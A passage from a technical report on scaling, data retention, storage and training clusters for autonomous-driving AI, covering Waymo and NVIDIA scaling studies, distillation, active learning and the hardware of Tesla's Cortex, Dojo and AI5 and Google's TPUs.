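The result is limited evidence about safety, because a scenario counted as failed if the model either caused a collision or drove a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. A car that waited cautiously where the human had pushed ahead could therefore count as a failure, just like one that crashed.

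### Many samples from a small model

A developer can also use more computing at inference. The Waymo models predict probabilities, so running one repeatedly on the same scene produces different futures, such as a cyclist turning or riding on. The team drew between 8 and 1,024 samples from three models of different sizes, grouped each set into six representative paths and compared these with what had happened.

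Drawing more samples improved the scores of all three models, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusual manoeuvre. With enough samples, a small model matched a larger one with fewer samples. But each model's improvement levelled off. Above a certain amount of inference computing, drawing fewer samples from a larger model gave better results than using the same computing to draw more from a smaller one.

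Sampling has an advantage for a car because all the samples can share one reading of the model's parameters, whereas each text token needs a new reading. Drawing 128 samples from the 118-million-parameter model takes about 2.7 trillion operations. A Thor chip running at 40 per cent of its INT8 peak would do that in 7 milliseconds, but the intermediate results, which grow with the number of samples, could add considerably to the time. The car could also draw more samples at a busy junction than on an empty road, and the team recommends further research on this approach.

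### NVIDIA's study of 16 to 8,192 hours

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that turns camera images directly into a path. They built ten datasets at NVIDIA, ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the one before. They tested two image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which gave complete models of 18.4 million and 31.5 million parameters. Training the smaller model on the largest dataset took about a day on eight A100s.

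The main open-loop score was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions three seconds ahead. With one camera and the smaller network, doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced this error by 2.6 per cent, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres.

The team fitted a curve to the ten results and calculated how much more data the smaller model would need to improve further.

| Reduction in error | Additional driving |
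|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | 273,000 hours |

Grzywaczewski's fleet of 100 cars would take 16 months to record 273,000 hours, and the predicted position would improve by less than five centimetres. The data requirement rises so steeply because this curve also levels off at a minimum error. With the published parameters, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7 per cent, so a 5 per cent reduction is most of the improvement still possible.

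ResNet-50, a larger network, matched the smaller network's best result with about 3,000 hours of training data instead of 8,192, a reduction of 63 per cent. For lane changes, the reduction was 78 per cent. But ResNet-50 does about twice as much arithmetic per image, both in the cluster and in the car.

Adding side cameras hardly changed the average error but improved performance on lane changes and turns by 4 to 5 per cent. These manoeuvres made up only 8 per cent of the data, so a developer who looked only at the average might conclude that the side cameras were useless.

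In closed-loop simulation, the team measured how far the models drove before leaving the road on two motorway routes with little traffic. The distance increased with the amount of data up to 256 hours and then stayed at around one kilometre, which a car at 110 km/h covers in 33 seconds. Neither a larger planning network nor altered training images helped. The team suspects that the model had learned only from good driving, so it had never seen how to recover after drifting towards the edge of the lane.

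### Where the two studies agree

| | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Input | lists of objects, lanes and traffic lights | images from one or three cameras |
| Driving data | 447,000 hours | 16 to 8,192 hours |
| Models | 84, up to 118 million parameters | two, with 18.4 and 31.5 million parameters |
| Prediction | eight road users, 11 seconds | the car itself, 3 seconds |
| Training budget | fixed at seven levels | grows with the dataset |
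| Closed-loop result | failures keep falling | no gain after 256 hours |

Both teams found that prediction error falls smoothly with scale, with diminishing returns, and that model size and dataset size should grow together. Only Waymo's design can show how to divide a given computing budget between the two. NVIDIA trained about 50 times as much on its largest dataset as on its smallest, so its results can't separate the effect of more data from that of more computing.

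The closed-loop results conflict, and the experiments differ in too many ways to explain why. NVIDIA's model trained on real images but had to interpret simulated ones, whereas Waymo's received clean lists of objects. Waymo's software also chose among 128 paths. NVIDIA's model produced only one and had no information about the previous few seconds. Earlier work doesn't resolve the conflict, because Naumann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues as another early plateau, while Baniodeh and colleagues cite it as evidence of a power law in both kinds of test.

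Because of the conflict, a better open-loop score alone isn't a safe reason for a developer to buy a larger cluster. Closed-loop tests have to confirm the gain, and they need simulation capacity in addition to the training machines.

### Scaling perception

Waymo has since run a similar experiment on perception, which its 2025 study left out. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks that find objects in camera, lidar and radar data. The networks had 25 million to 483 million parameters and learned from up to 50 million examples, drawn from 169,000 hours of driving. The experiments took more than 10²² FLOP, or about 14,000 hours on one H100 at 20 per cent of its peak.

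Larger networks and larger datasets both reduced the error, but the results did not follow a clean power law. The team enlarged only the central part of the network. Another network produced most of the labels, and mistakes in those labels may have limited what the models could learn. At a fixed computing budget, a smaller model with more data did better than a larger model with less.

Model size made a large difference on a public test, which scores detection from 0 to 100 and also checks which way each object faces.

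| Parameters | Overall score | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| 96 million | 71.5 | 66.8 |
| 483 million | 78.3 | 75.1 |

Data quality also mattered. For the middle model, training on the 50 million examples, most of them labelled automatically, raised the score by 4.7 points. Further training on only 600,000 human-labelled segments added another 4.2 points. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain as much from better labels as from more machines.

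These rules may not carry over to other kinds of model. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of networks that generate driving video, argues that the scaling law from *VaViM and VaVAM* doesn't apply directly to its own models, because they learn by removing noise from video instead of predicting one token after another.

### Alpamayo: what size and reasoning add

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are far larger than any in these experiments. *Alpamayo-R1* compares versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The largest had 14 times as many parameters as the smallest and 11 per cent less path error. Some of the gain may come from the image encoder, which also differed between versions.

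Adding the planned route to the input of a 0.5-billion-parameter version had a larger effect, cutting its error by 17 per cent, from 0.955 to 0.794 metres. In the test with a fixed number of training steps, increasing the dataset from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments cut the error by 13 per cent, but going from 500,000 to two million cut it by less than 1 per cent. A longer training run might have made better use of the largest dataset.

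Written reasoning reduced the error in difficult scenes from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. In 75 closed-loop scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but the uncertainty was two to three points, so this drop could easily be chance. The distance driven between events that were the car's fault stayed the same.

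Reasoning takes up most of the model's time. NVIDIA reports a total of 99 milliseconds on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation GPU:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encode the images | 3 ms |
| Read them into the language model | 17 ms |
| Write 40 tokens of reasoning | 70 ms |
| Draw the path | 9 ms |

Without reasoning, the total is 29 milliseconds. If the model also writes the path token by token, the total rises to 312.

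The 99 milliseconds probably don't apply to the public ten-billion-parameter model. That GPU moves about 1.8 terabytes per second, so reading eight billion 16-bit parameters for each token takes at least 9 milliseconds, and generating 40 tokens would take over 350. The reported 1.75 milliseconds per token suggests that a much smaller version was timed. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, which shows that the model can control a real vehicle but doesn't establish a failure rate.

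*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the public model on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer with the same rated memory bandwidth as Thor. Generating one path took about four seconds. The model generated ten tokens per second, or about 100 milliseconds per token, and reading the parameters accounts for at least 60 of those milliseconds.

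Generating six paths took 13.33 seconds because the model wrote separate reasoning for each. Jeon and colleagues had it reason once and draw all six paths from that reasoning. This change and more efficient low-level code cut the time to 4.10 seconds. The path error rose from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, and in simulation the distance the car drove before its first failure stayed about the same. As with Waymo's small models, drawing several paths was an efficient way to use more computing, while repeating the reasoning used a lot of computing and added little.

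### Distillation: from the cluster to the car

A model that takes four seconds to plan can still serve as the teacher in distillation, which is done in the data centre. The developer runs it on recorded scenes and trains a small model, the student, on its output, often alongside the recorded human driving. The teacher's output contains more information than an ordinary label. For example, it may give a 70 per cent probability that a blurred shape is a cyclist, where a human annotator would only write "cyclist".

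*WPT* (2025) provides a measured example of what the student loses.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Average path error | 0.62 m | 0.66 m |
| Collision rate | 0.14% | 0.24% |
| Time per plan | 286 ms | 64 ms |

The student is more than four times as fast and its path error is only 6 per cent higher, but its collision rate is 71 per cent higher. A developer who compared only the average path error would badly underestimate the drop in performance.

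How far a student model falls behind its teacher varies between systems. In *RT-VLA* (2026), a small model scored 34 in closed-loop driving when trained without a teacher and 85 when trained with one. The student in *Orion-Lite* (2026) scored higher than its teacher, perhaps because it also learned from recorded driving and had a simpler task. At Waymo, distillation improved the 25-million-parameter perception network by 4.7 per cent over training on human labels alone. The 483-million-parameter network had scored 30 points more than the smallest one in the size comparison, so a student that small probably remains far behind its teacher.

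With distillation, the car's computer doesn't limit the size of the model in the cluster. Tesla used distillation to fit FSD v14 onto HW3, and NVIDIA plans for its commercial use. The licence for Alpamayo 2 Super allows carmakers to develop and sell derived models, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, a Chinese news report. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents larger models as a foundation for those that have to run in the car.

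The teacher model still uses the cluster after it has been trained. If the 32-billion-parameter language model in Alpamayo 2 Super processed a billion images once, at 160 tokens each, it and the image encoder would need about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 15,000 GPU-hours on the same H100 assumptions, or roughly a fifth of the estimated training run for Alpamayo 1.5. Generating written reasoning would require more computation.

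A developer can also keep the large, slow model in the car beside a fast one, as Waymo does. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) combines a slow reasoning model with a 337-million-parameter network that updates the car's path. During training, the researchers varied how out of date the reasoning was, so the fast network learned to handle outdated reasoning. Its path error fell from 3.7 to 3.1 centimetres, even in a test with no delay. Keeping both models preserves more of the large model's abilities than distillation does, but the car needs enough memory for both.

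### Secret data, averages and extrapolation

Outsiders can't repeat the Waymo and NVIDIA studies because the recordings are private. They can't repeat Alpamayo's training either because, as KE:SAI notes, NVIDIA published the first model's parameters but not its 80,000 hours of training data or the full training recipe. KE:SAI released its own code and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures. Its small model outperformed Alpamayo in simulation, which illustrates that a scaling curve describes only one design.

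The scores are also averages over mostly ordinary driving. In NVIDIA's data, 92 per cent of the examples show a car keeping to its lane. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 examples and the model's error there is ten times the average, eliminating that error would improve the overall score by only 0.1 per cent, which the experiment could hardly detect. Fatal crashes are rarer still. At the average American rate of road deaths, less than a tenth of a death would be expected in Waymo's 5.6 million miles.

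Collecting more recordings of the same kind is an inefficient way to learn about rare dangers. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. A scaling law fitted to random samples may therefore overstate how much driving data developers need if they can find the useful recordings.

Extrapolation can also underestimate the data needed. When NVIDIA's team fitted its curve to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, the curve predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192. That forecast extended to only four times the size of the largest dataset used in the fit. The estimate of 273,000 hours for a 5 per cent gain extends to 34 times the size of the largest dataset tested, so the real requirement could be much higher, or the gain could be unattainable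 for that model. Waymo's exponents are similarly limited because they come from models with at most 118 million parameters. A developer planning a ten-billion-parameter model would need to run new experiments on a series of smaller versions of it.

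## How long driving data stay useful and how much must be stored

An old driving recording may no longer match the car's sensors, or the model may have nothing left to learn from it. Scaling experiments nevertheless count every hour of driving equally, whatever its age. The data lifespan is how long a recording stays useful for training or how long the developer has to keep it for other reasons. It determines how much storage the developer needs and how many times the developer can train on a recording before it expires.

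### What makes a recording obsolete

A new sensor setup can make a whole archive of driving data less useful at once. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz (*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, 2025) simulated the same street scenes from the camera positions of an SUV and of a small car, whose cameras sat closer together and 50 centimetres lower. They trained six object detectors on the SUV's images and tested them on the small car's. On a scale from 0 to 100, these detectors scored on average 18.5 points lower than detectors trained on the small car's images.

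Training on a mixture of camera layouts doesn't solve the problem. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, a study from Porsche, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on six layouts and tested it on three others. It scored 38 to 71 per cent lower than detectors trained on those three. All the detectors were weak and were trained on only 80 simulated scenes, so networks trained on a large fleet's data may generalize better to new layouts.

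Lidars differ from one another far more than cameras do, according to *3DLabelProp* (2025). They vary in range, field of view, point density, sensitivity and scanning rate. When a detector trained on one public dataset did poorly on another, *AutoExpert* (2025) attributed the poor results to these differences.

For the same test, the researchers had to translate one dataset's 30 object classes into the other's categories. A developer who decides to label electric scooters separately from bicycles faces a similar task, because the old images are still usable once their labels are updated.

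Changes in the street matter more for some uses of driving data than for others. A recording of a junction that the city has since rebuilt is a poor source for a map, but developers can still use it to train a model on how cyclists behave. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists several causes of gradual change, including the seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technology. Because seasons recur, a developer who deletes recordings purely by age could discard last winter's recordings of snow just before the next winter.

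A recording can also become redundant because the model has already learned what similar scenes can teach it. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* describes this with a formula:

gain from n added clips = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

The largest gain that one type of data can bring is a, and τ is the number of clips the model needs to reach 63 per cent of it. Three times as many clips bring 95 per cent. In one experiment, clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, while clips from Pittsburgh kept helping for longer. Clips from Las Vegas brought the smallest gain, which levelled off early. Clips that no longer improve a small model can become useful again, since a larger model may still learn from them.

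### Converting and relabelling old recordings

Embacher and colleagues also tested software that converts old data by building a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene and rendering it from the new camera positions. Detectors trained on the converted images recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on average, but the benefit varied widely.

| Detector | Trained on the small car's images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on converted SUV images |
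|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| Average of all six | 50.3 | 31.8 | 42.5 |

The conversion software needed about 1.5 hours to learn each scene. If a scene lasts 20 seconds, converting an hour of driving takes about 270 hours. Converting the 80,000 hours behind Alpamayo 1.5 would take 21 million hours, about 300 times the GPU-hours estimated earlier for training the model itself. Newer reconstruction methods are faster, but if conversion takes anything like this much computing, a developer would convert only the rare and valuable recordings.

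Waymo's researchers have developed a method, *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that can use footage from other companies' cameras. They reconstructed about 100,000 ten-second scenes from Waymo's recordings and rendered what a dashcam would have seen in each. They then trained a model to do the reverse, generating eight camera views and a lidar scan from a single dashcam video. The model can also take video from other self-driving cars, which suggests that a developer could use it on its own older recordings.

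Twenty-six people compared the results with those of two other methods. They ranked the new method's images best in 83 per cent of the dashcam cases and its lidar scans best in 68 per cent. These rankings don't show that the generated surroundings are correct. A forward-facing dashcam doesn't record what is behind the car, so the model has to invent it.

Labels are easier to replace than images. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving-simulation challenge, kept the existing object labels on NVIDIA's clips and used software to add the map labels its model needed.

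A developer can prepare for later sensor changes by recording more detail than current cars need. NVIDIA notes that collection cars may have higher resolution and frame rates than production cars, and that engineers reduce the data to make different sensor sets consistent. They can't recover detail that was never recorded, so an old two-megapixel image can't match a new 17-megapixel one.

Lists of objects and their movements stay useful after the sensors that produced them are replaced. The 84 Waymo models in the scaling study were trained on such lists, so a new camera wouldn't by itself make their 447,000 hours of training data unusable.

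### Waymo's change from 29 cameras to 13

Waymo reused data across sensor generations in its latest change of hardware. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the change cut the cameras from 29 to 13 and the lidars from five to four. Waymo (2026) says its new 17-megapixel sensor lets the car see all around with fewer cameras than five- or eight-megapixel sensors would need.

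Waymo (2024) wrote in August 2024, when it presented the system, that its models learn from the whole fleet's experience, including on earlier hardware, and that this "drastically reduces the miles needed" to train and validate them. By then the new sensors had covered only thousands of miles on roads, plus millions in simulation. Waymo expected to reach driverless operation in about half the time, and the system reached it 18 months later, in February 2026.

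So old recordings kept some value through a large sensor change, but Waymo doesn't say how many miles of driving they saved or separate their effect from that of better models and simulators. Validation may benefit less from old data than training does, because Wang and colleagues argue that each type of vehicle still needs its own rigorous tests, even if its model learned from many types.

### Records that have to be kept

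Some recordings must be stored even if they are useless for training. Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code requires a self-driving car to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must remain available for three years. This requirement hardly affects the size of an archive. At one terabyte an hour, 30 seconds of data take up about eight gigabytes, and a thousand collisions would take up about eight terabytes.

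Testing can require far more storage. In the presentation *Inside NVIDIA's AI Infrastructure for Self-Driving Cars*, Farabet (2019) expected NVIDIA's test recordings to grow to hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Engineers need a stable test set to compare successive versions of the software. They may also need to know which data produced a particular model. Farabet's *How MagLev Speeds Autonomous Vehicles to Superhuman Levels of Safety* describes a system that lets engineers trace the last version that worked, and its dataset, when a new model performs worse. They can retrain that version only if the dataset still exists.

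Privacy law can limit how long companies may keep driving data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows them to keep identifiable personal data, which can include faces and number plates, only for as long as they need it for the purpose for which they process it.

### Stored volume equals intake times lifespan

If a developer records the same amount every year and deletes each recording when its lifespan ends, the archive settles at a constant size:

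stored volume = yearly intake × lifespan

The 100-car fleet in NVIDIA's 2017 planning calculation produces 208 petabytes of raw data a year.

| Lifespan | Everything kept | 1 per cent kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 208 PB | 2.1 PB |
| 3 years | 624 PB | 6.2 PB |
| 5 years | 1,040 PB | 10.4 PB |

A backup copy doubles these figures. Compressing the video about 60-fold, as NVIDIA did for its open dataset, would reduce the 624 petabytes to about ten. Unlike selection, which discards most recordings, compression keeps them all but loses some detail.

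The archive takes a full data lifespan to reach its final size, which increases as the fleet grows, cameras improve and shifts lengthen. In an example from NVIDIA's later planning article, 50 cars, each with ten cameras and 4,000 hours of driving a year, produce 1,728 petabytes a year, eight times as much as the fleet of 100. NVIDIA assumes that only 40 per cent of this is useful, but three years of the useful data still come to about 2,070 petabytes.

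A developer that keeps only 1 per cent of its recordings still has to store the rest until it has chosen which to keep. Suppose it holds everything for a month while software searches the recordings, then keeps 1 per cent for five years. The month of unsorted recordings takes up 17 petabytes and the five-year archive takes up 10, so halving the search time would save more space than halving the time the archive is kept.

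Dividing the size of a data set by its intake rate gives an estimate of how many months or weeks of recordings it holds. In 2019 NVIDIA had an active training and test set of 15 petabytes. One of Farabet's slides gives the intake as more than one petabyte a month, and another as one petabyte a week. The set held up to 15 months of recordings by the first figure and about 15 weeks by the second. Neither result measures how long recordings stayed in the set, because the collection was still growing.

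### How many training runs fit into a lifespan

A recording can be used in only as many successive training runs as fit into the time it stays useful. In the 2017 calculation, one run took 166 days on a single machine, and the team's target was seven days.

| Lifespan | Complete 166-day runs | Complete 7-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 52 |
| 3 years | 6 | 156 |
| 5 years | 11 | 260 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that training starts as soon as the car records the data. If the fleet takes a year to collect the dataset, the oldest data have only two of their three useful years left when the first run begins, which is enough time for four slow runs before any data expire.

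Successive runs matter because a team uses the errors of one model to choose the data for the next. Three rounds of selection and retraining would take 498 days at the slow speed and three weeks at the fast one. If data stay useful for one year, they would be out of date before the slow rounds finished.

Tripling the useful lifespan of driving data allows as many additional training runs as tripling the number of machines, if training speeds up in proportion to cluster size. The longer lifespan requires three times the storage rather than three times the computing hardware, but only the larger cluster gives engineers their results sooner.

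### Choosing the recordings worth keeping

Active learning uses a model's outputs to help choose its training data. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes how NVIDIA did this. The team trained six detectors on the same 100,000 images and ran them on the rest of a collection of about 850,000. It then added the images on which the detectors' outputs differed most to the training set, because those images probably contained something the detectors had not yet learned.

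| Training images | Detection score |
|---|---|
| 300,000, with random additions | 67.7 |
| 300,000, with chosen additions | 70.9 |
| All 850,000 | 69.0 |
| 402,000 different images, with difficult ones repeated | 73.2 |

Training on the chosen images gave better results than training on the full collection, probably because the remaining images increased the share of ordinary scenes. The full collection gave the best score for cars, 92.3 compared with 91.9 for the set with repeated images, but a much lower score for bicycles, 55.6 compared with 65.3.

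The team then automatically searched two million unlabelled night images for pedestrians and cyclists and selected 19,000, or about 1 per cent. Experts picked the same number by hand. On test images from both selections, the automatic selection improved bicycle detection by 5.9 points and the manual selection by 1.4. Half of those test images came from the automatic selection, which gave it an advantage. On the experts' test images alone, the automatic selection improved bicycle detection by 3.2 points and the manual selection by 2.3, while the gains for people were nearly equal.

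Later studies applied data selection to models that plan the car's path. *ActiveAD* (2024) reports slightly better planning after training on 30 per cent of nuScenes, a public dataset, than after training on all of it. But the training part of nuScenes has only 700 scenes of 20 seconds each, so the comparison is between about 70 minutes of driving and about four hours.

*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* used larger collections. The researchers ran small trials to see how much each type of scene helped, then kept adding clips from whichever type had the largest expected gain. Their model drove as well with 2,400 of the 4,141 clips as with all of them, even though that collection already left out much of the trivial driving. In a less filtered collection, about 720 chosen clips were as good as 4,000 random ones.

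With 4,000 clips, choosing those about which the model was most uncertain scored 73.5 there, compared with 80.4 for random selection. NVIDIA had earlier succeeded with a similar idea in object detection, so a method that works for detecting objects may fail for planning. A developer should test a selection rule before using it to delete data.

Teams can select data much more strictly than these studies did. The *AXE* team kept 1,400 of about 10,000 labelled clips, in a dataset of about 300,000. It looked for scenarios in which its model had failed and for scenes unlike those it already had.

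### What the car uploads and what it discards

Selecting recordings in the data centre reduces labelling and training, but they must first be transferred there. In 2019, NVIDIA's 30 collection cars stored unprocessed camera data on solid-state drives, and a purpose-built system uploaded it. This lets developers decide later which data to use, but it suits a small test fleet better than thousands of taxis.

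If the 13 cameras on a Waymo car produce 20 gigabytes per second, the unconfirmed figure used earlier, the car generates 720 terabytes in a ten-hour day. A fleet of 4,000 would generate almost three exabytes a day. Even compressed 60-fold, the video would total about 17 exabytes a year, and keeping three years of it would take more than 50. Waymo trains on extracts from its recordings, so it probably keeps only a fraction of the video its cameras produce, but it hasn't said how large that fraction is or how much the cars discard before uploading.

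Connection speed also limits how much data a car can upload. At 50 megabits per second, a car can upload 225 gigabytes in ten hours, about 2 per cent of its 12 terabytes of compressed video. A taxi could transfer all 12 terabytes at its depot in under three hours over a ten-gigabit cable. Private cars seldom have such a connection, so they have to filter their data more strictly.

One way to filter is to record continuously over the oldest data and save the last half-minute when an event such as hard braking triggers a save. Ten such clips a day would total five minutes out of ten hours, or less than 1 per cent. But a trigger catches only what the car or its driver reacts to. If the software overlooks a pedestrian and nothing happens, the car records over the data that would have shown the error.

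NVIDIA advises developers to search their whole archive again whenever their models improve. A new search can reveal such errors, but not in recordings the car has discarded. If cars also uploaded a small random sample, some of those recordings would be kept, and developers could estimate how common each situation is, which they can't do from unusual events alone.

Discarding frames carries a similar risk. Liu and colleagues found that extra frames helped some driving models but not others, so a developer who had saved only one frame per second for an older model would have no extra frames for a newer model that benefits from them.

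### How to measure a lifespan

The lifespans of one, three and five years are planning assumptions, and there is little published evidence on how quickly driving data lose their value. *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024) used a simulator to vary the lighting, weather, season and camera in images of traffic signs. Such tests can measure how sensitive a model is to a change, but not how often that change happens on real roads.

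*Drift Happens* (2026), a general study of machine learning, describes a method that developers could apply to dated driving recordings. Researchers train one model on all data up to the end of each period, then test every model on every period. Developers could, for example, train a driving model on recordings up to 2023 and measure how its errors grow on recordings from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

Measuring how fast a model ages doesn't show how long its training data stay useful. A model trained only on old recordings may drive badly in a new car, but the same recordings may still improve a model that also learns from new ones. To check whether the oldest year of data still helps, a developer could train one model with it and one without it, then test both on current driving. If the results are the same, that year no longer helps this model, though a larger one might still learn from it.

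## Training and simulation clusters: what developers disclose

Developers announce the size of their clusters in shareholder reports, at product launches and in executives' posts. They usually give the number of chips or megawatts but seldom say how much of that capacity they use for self-driving. Tesla publishes the most figures and Waymo almost none.

### Tesla's Cortex clusters

In 2021 Tesla trained its driving networks on a cluster of NVIDIA A100 GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the training set was about a million ten-second clips and took up 1.5 petabytes. That is only about 2,800 hours of driving, but each hour took up seven times as much space as an hour in NVIDIA's own open dataset.

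Patel and Kostovic (2023) estimated in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* that Tesla had about 16,000 A100s and 4,000 older V100s by mid-2023. Their combined 16-bit rating equals that of about 5,600 H100s. Tesla then built a cluster called Cortex at its Texas factory, and later a second one beside it. Musk said Cortex would hold about 100,000 H100 and H200 GPUs. The first figure in the table comes from Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*, and the others come from Tesla's quarterly reports.

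| Quarter | Cortex 1 | Cortex 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 81,000 H100 equivalents | – |
| Q1 2026 | over 100,000 H100 equivalents | over 130,000 H100 equivalents, including expected capacity |
| Q2 2026 | over 90 MW | over 115 MW |
| Q3 2026 | over 105 MW | over 120 MW |

Tesla switched from reporting computing capacity in H100 equivalents to reporting it in megawatts between its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). If both updates describe roughly the same machines, each H100 equivalent draws about 0.9 kilowatts, which is plausible for a 700-watt chip and its share of a server. At that rate, the 225 megawatts of the third quarter would equal about 250,000 H100s. But megawatts are a poor measure of computing, because a newer chip does more arithmetic with the same power.

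Tesla has built its clusters more slowly than it planned. In 2024 Musk expected Cortex to need 130 megawatts that year and over 500 within another 18 months, according to Teslarati. More than two years later, the two clusters together have less than half of the 500 megawatts. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) gives the current plan as 400 megawatts by the end of 2026. Tesla added about 20 megawatts in the third quarter and would have to add 175 in the fourth to meet that plan.

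Tesla says Cortex 2 supports software for both vehicles and humanoid robots, and Musk described the first cluster the same way. Tesla hasn't published how it divides the capacity between vehicles and robots.

Even so, Cortex is much larger than the planning estimates would suggest. Six simultaneous week-long training runs of a model like Alpamayo 1.5 were estimated to need 313 machines, or about 2,500 H100s. The 230,000 H100 equivalents that Tesla listed in April are about 90 times that. Tesla may train much larger models on far more video, and it also needs capacity for labelling, simulation and robots. It may also have bought ahead of its needs. The cluster's size therefore doesn't show how much of it is needed for driving.

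### Dojo's end and revival

Dojo was Tesla's attempt to replace NVIDIA's GPUs with its own training computer. According to Patel and Kostovic, Tesla had been designing data-centre chips since about 2018 and planned to start volume production of the first, called D1, in 2022. Faults in the chip and the surrounding system delayed that until mid-2023. Each unit joined 25 chips in one package the size of a silicon wafer. The package had no memory directly attached, so Tesla had to design another chip to connect it to memory.

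That design suited the image networks Tesla was using, but Patel and Kostovic judged it unsuitable for large language models, which need far more memory bandwidth. Tesla's driving software has since moved towards the kind of network that language models use, so Dojo may have had the same problem as HW3.

Musk has given a different but compatible reason for ending Dojo. Tesla closed the project in August 2025, a month after he had said that Dojo 3 would be great. Electrek (2025) quotes him as saying that all paths had converged on AI6, a later chip for cars and robots, which made Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end". He also argued that Tesla shouldn't divide its engineers between two very different designs. The Decoder reported at the time that most of Tesla's training capacity would now come from NVIDIA and AMD.

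Musk revived the Dojo name in January 2026, saying that Dojo 3 would be for computing in space, according to TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"*. In April, Tesla told shareholders that it was developing Dojo 3 to reduce the cost of training over time, which sounds more like a chip for use on the ground. The roadmap in Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* again shows Dojo 3 as a chip for use in space. Tesla's 2026 quarterly tables of installed training capacity list only the two Cortex clusters.

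### AI5 as a training chip

Tesla intends to train on a chip that it designed for inference. When Musk ended Dojo, he wrote that AI5 and its successors would be "at least pretty good for training", according to TechSpot. In a post reproduced by Grabien, he suggested putting many of these chips on one board to reduce network cabling, and said the board could be called Dojo 3. Tesla finished designing AI5 in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* reports that volume production should start in April 2027 and that the first chips will go into robots and training clusters.

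HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), a Hungarian news item, puts Tesla's AI5 chip at 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS and compares it to an H100. The comparison is fair for eight-bit arithmetic, since NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 1,980 TOPS without the speedup from skipping zeros. The figure also fits Musk's claim that AI5 has ten times AI4's computing power, if he was comparing one AI5 with a car's two AI4 chips, which Patel and Kostovic put at 122 TOPS each.

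Training depends on memory bandwidth as well as eight-bit arithmetic. An H100 moves 3,350 gigabytes per second to and from its memory. Thor reaches 273 gigabytes per second, and AI5 uses the same family of memory, LPDDR5. Matching the H100 with memory like Thor's would take about 12 times as many data lines as Thor has.

Memory capacity is another limit. One common training method needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages used to calculate updates. In October Tesla cut AI5's memory by a third, to 72 gigabytes, so that it could produce more chips for its robots. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) quotes Musk as expecting a "negligible effect on performance". He may be right about inference, but in training, 72 gigabytes can hold this data for a 4.5-billion-parameter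 model, with no room for intermediate results. A ten-billion-parameter model would therefore need at least three chips.

A low price could make up for this. Lee (2026), in *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*, reports Musk's claim, made about cars and robots, that AI5 could offer two to three times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's products at about a tenth of the cost. If the price advantage also held in a cluster, and AI5 trained at 30 per cent of the speed of an NVIDIA chip, the chips for a given amount of training would cost about a third as much. But Tesla would need more than three times as many chips, and they would have to exchange gradients quickly enough to work together.

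### Waymo and Google's TPUs

Waymo trains on TPUs (tensor processing units), chips that its sister company Google designs for neural networks. In 2018 Waymo said TPUs let it train its networks up to 15 times more efficiently, but it didn't say what it had used before. It hasn't published how many TPUs it uses or which generation they are.

Google has announced training hardware that could be available for developing self-driving vehicles. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that one installation links 9,600 TPU 8t training chips, has two petabytes of memory and reaches 121 exaflops (121 billion billion floating-point operations per second). That works out at 12.6 petaflops and about 208 gigabytes per chip. The peak speed is probably for four-bit numbers, while training mostly uses longer ones.

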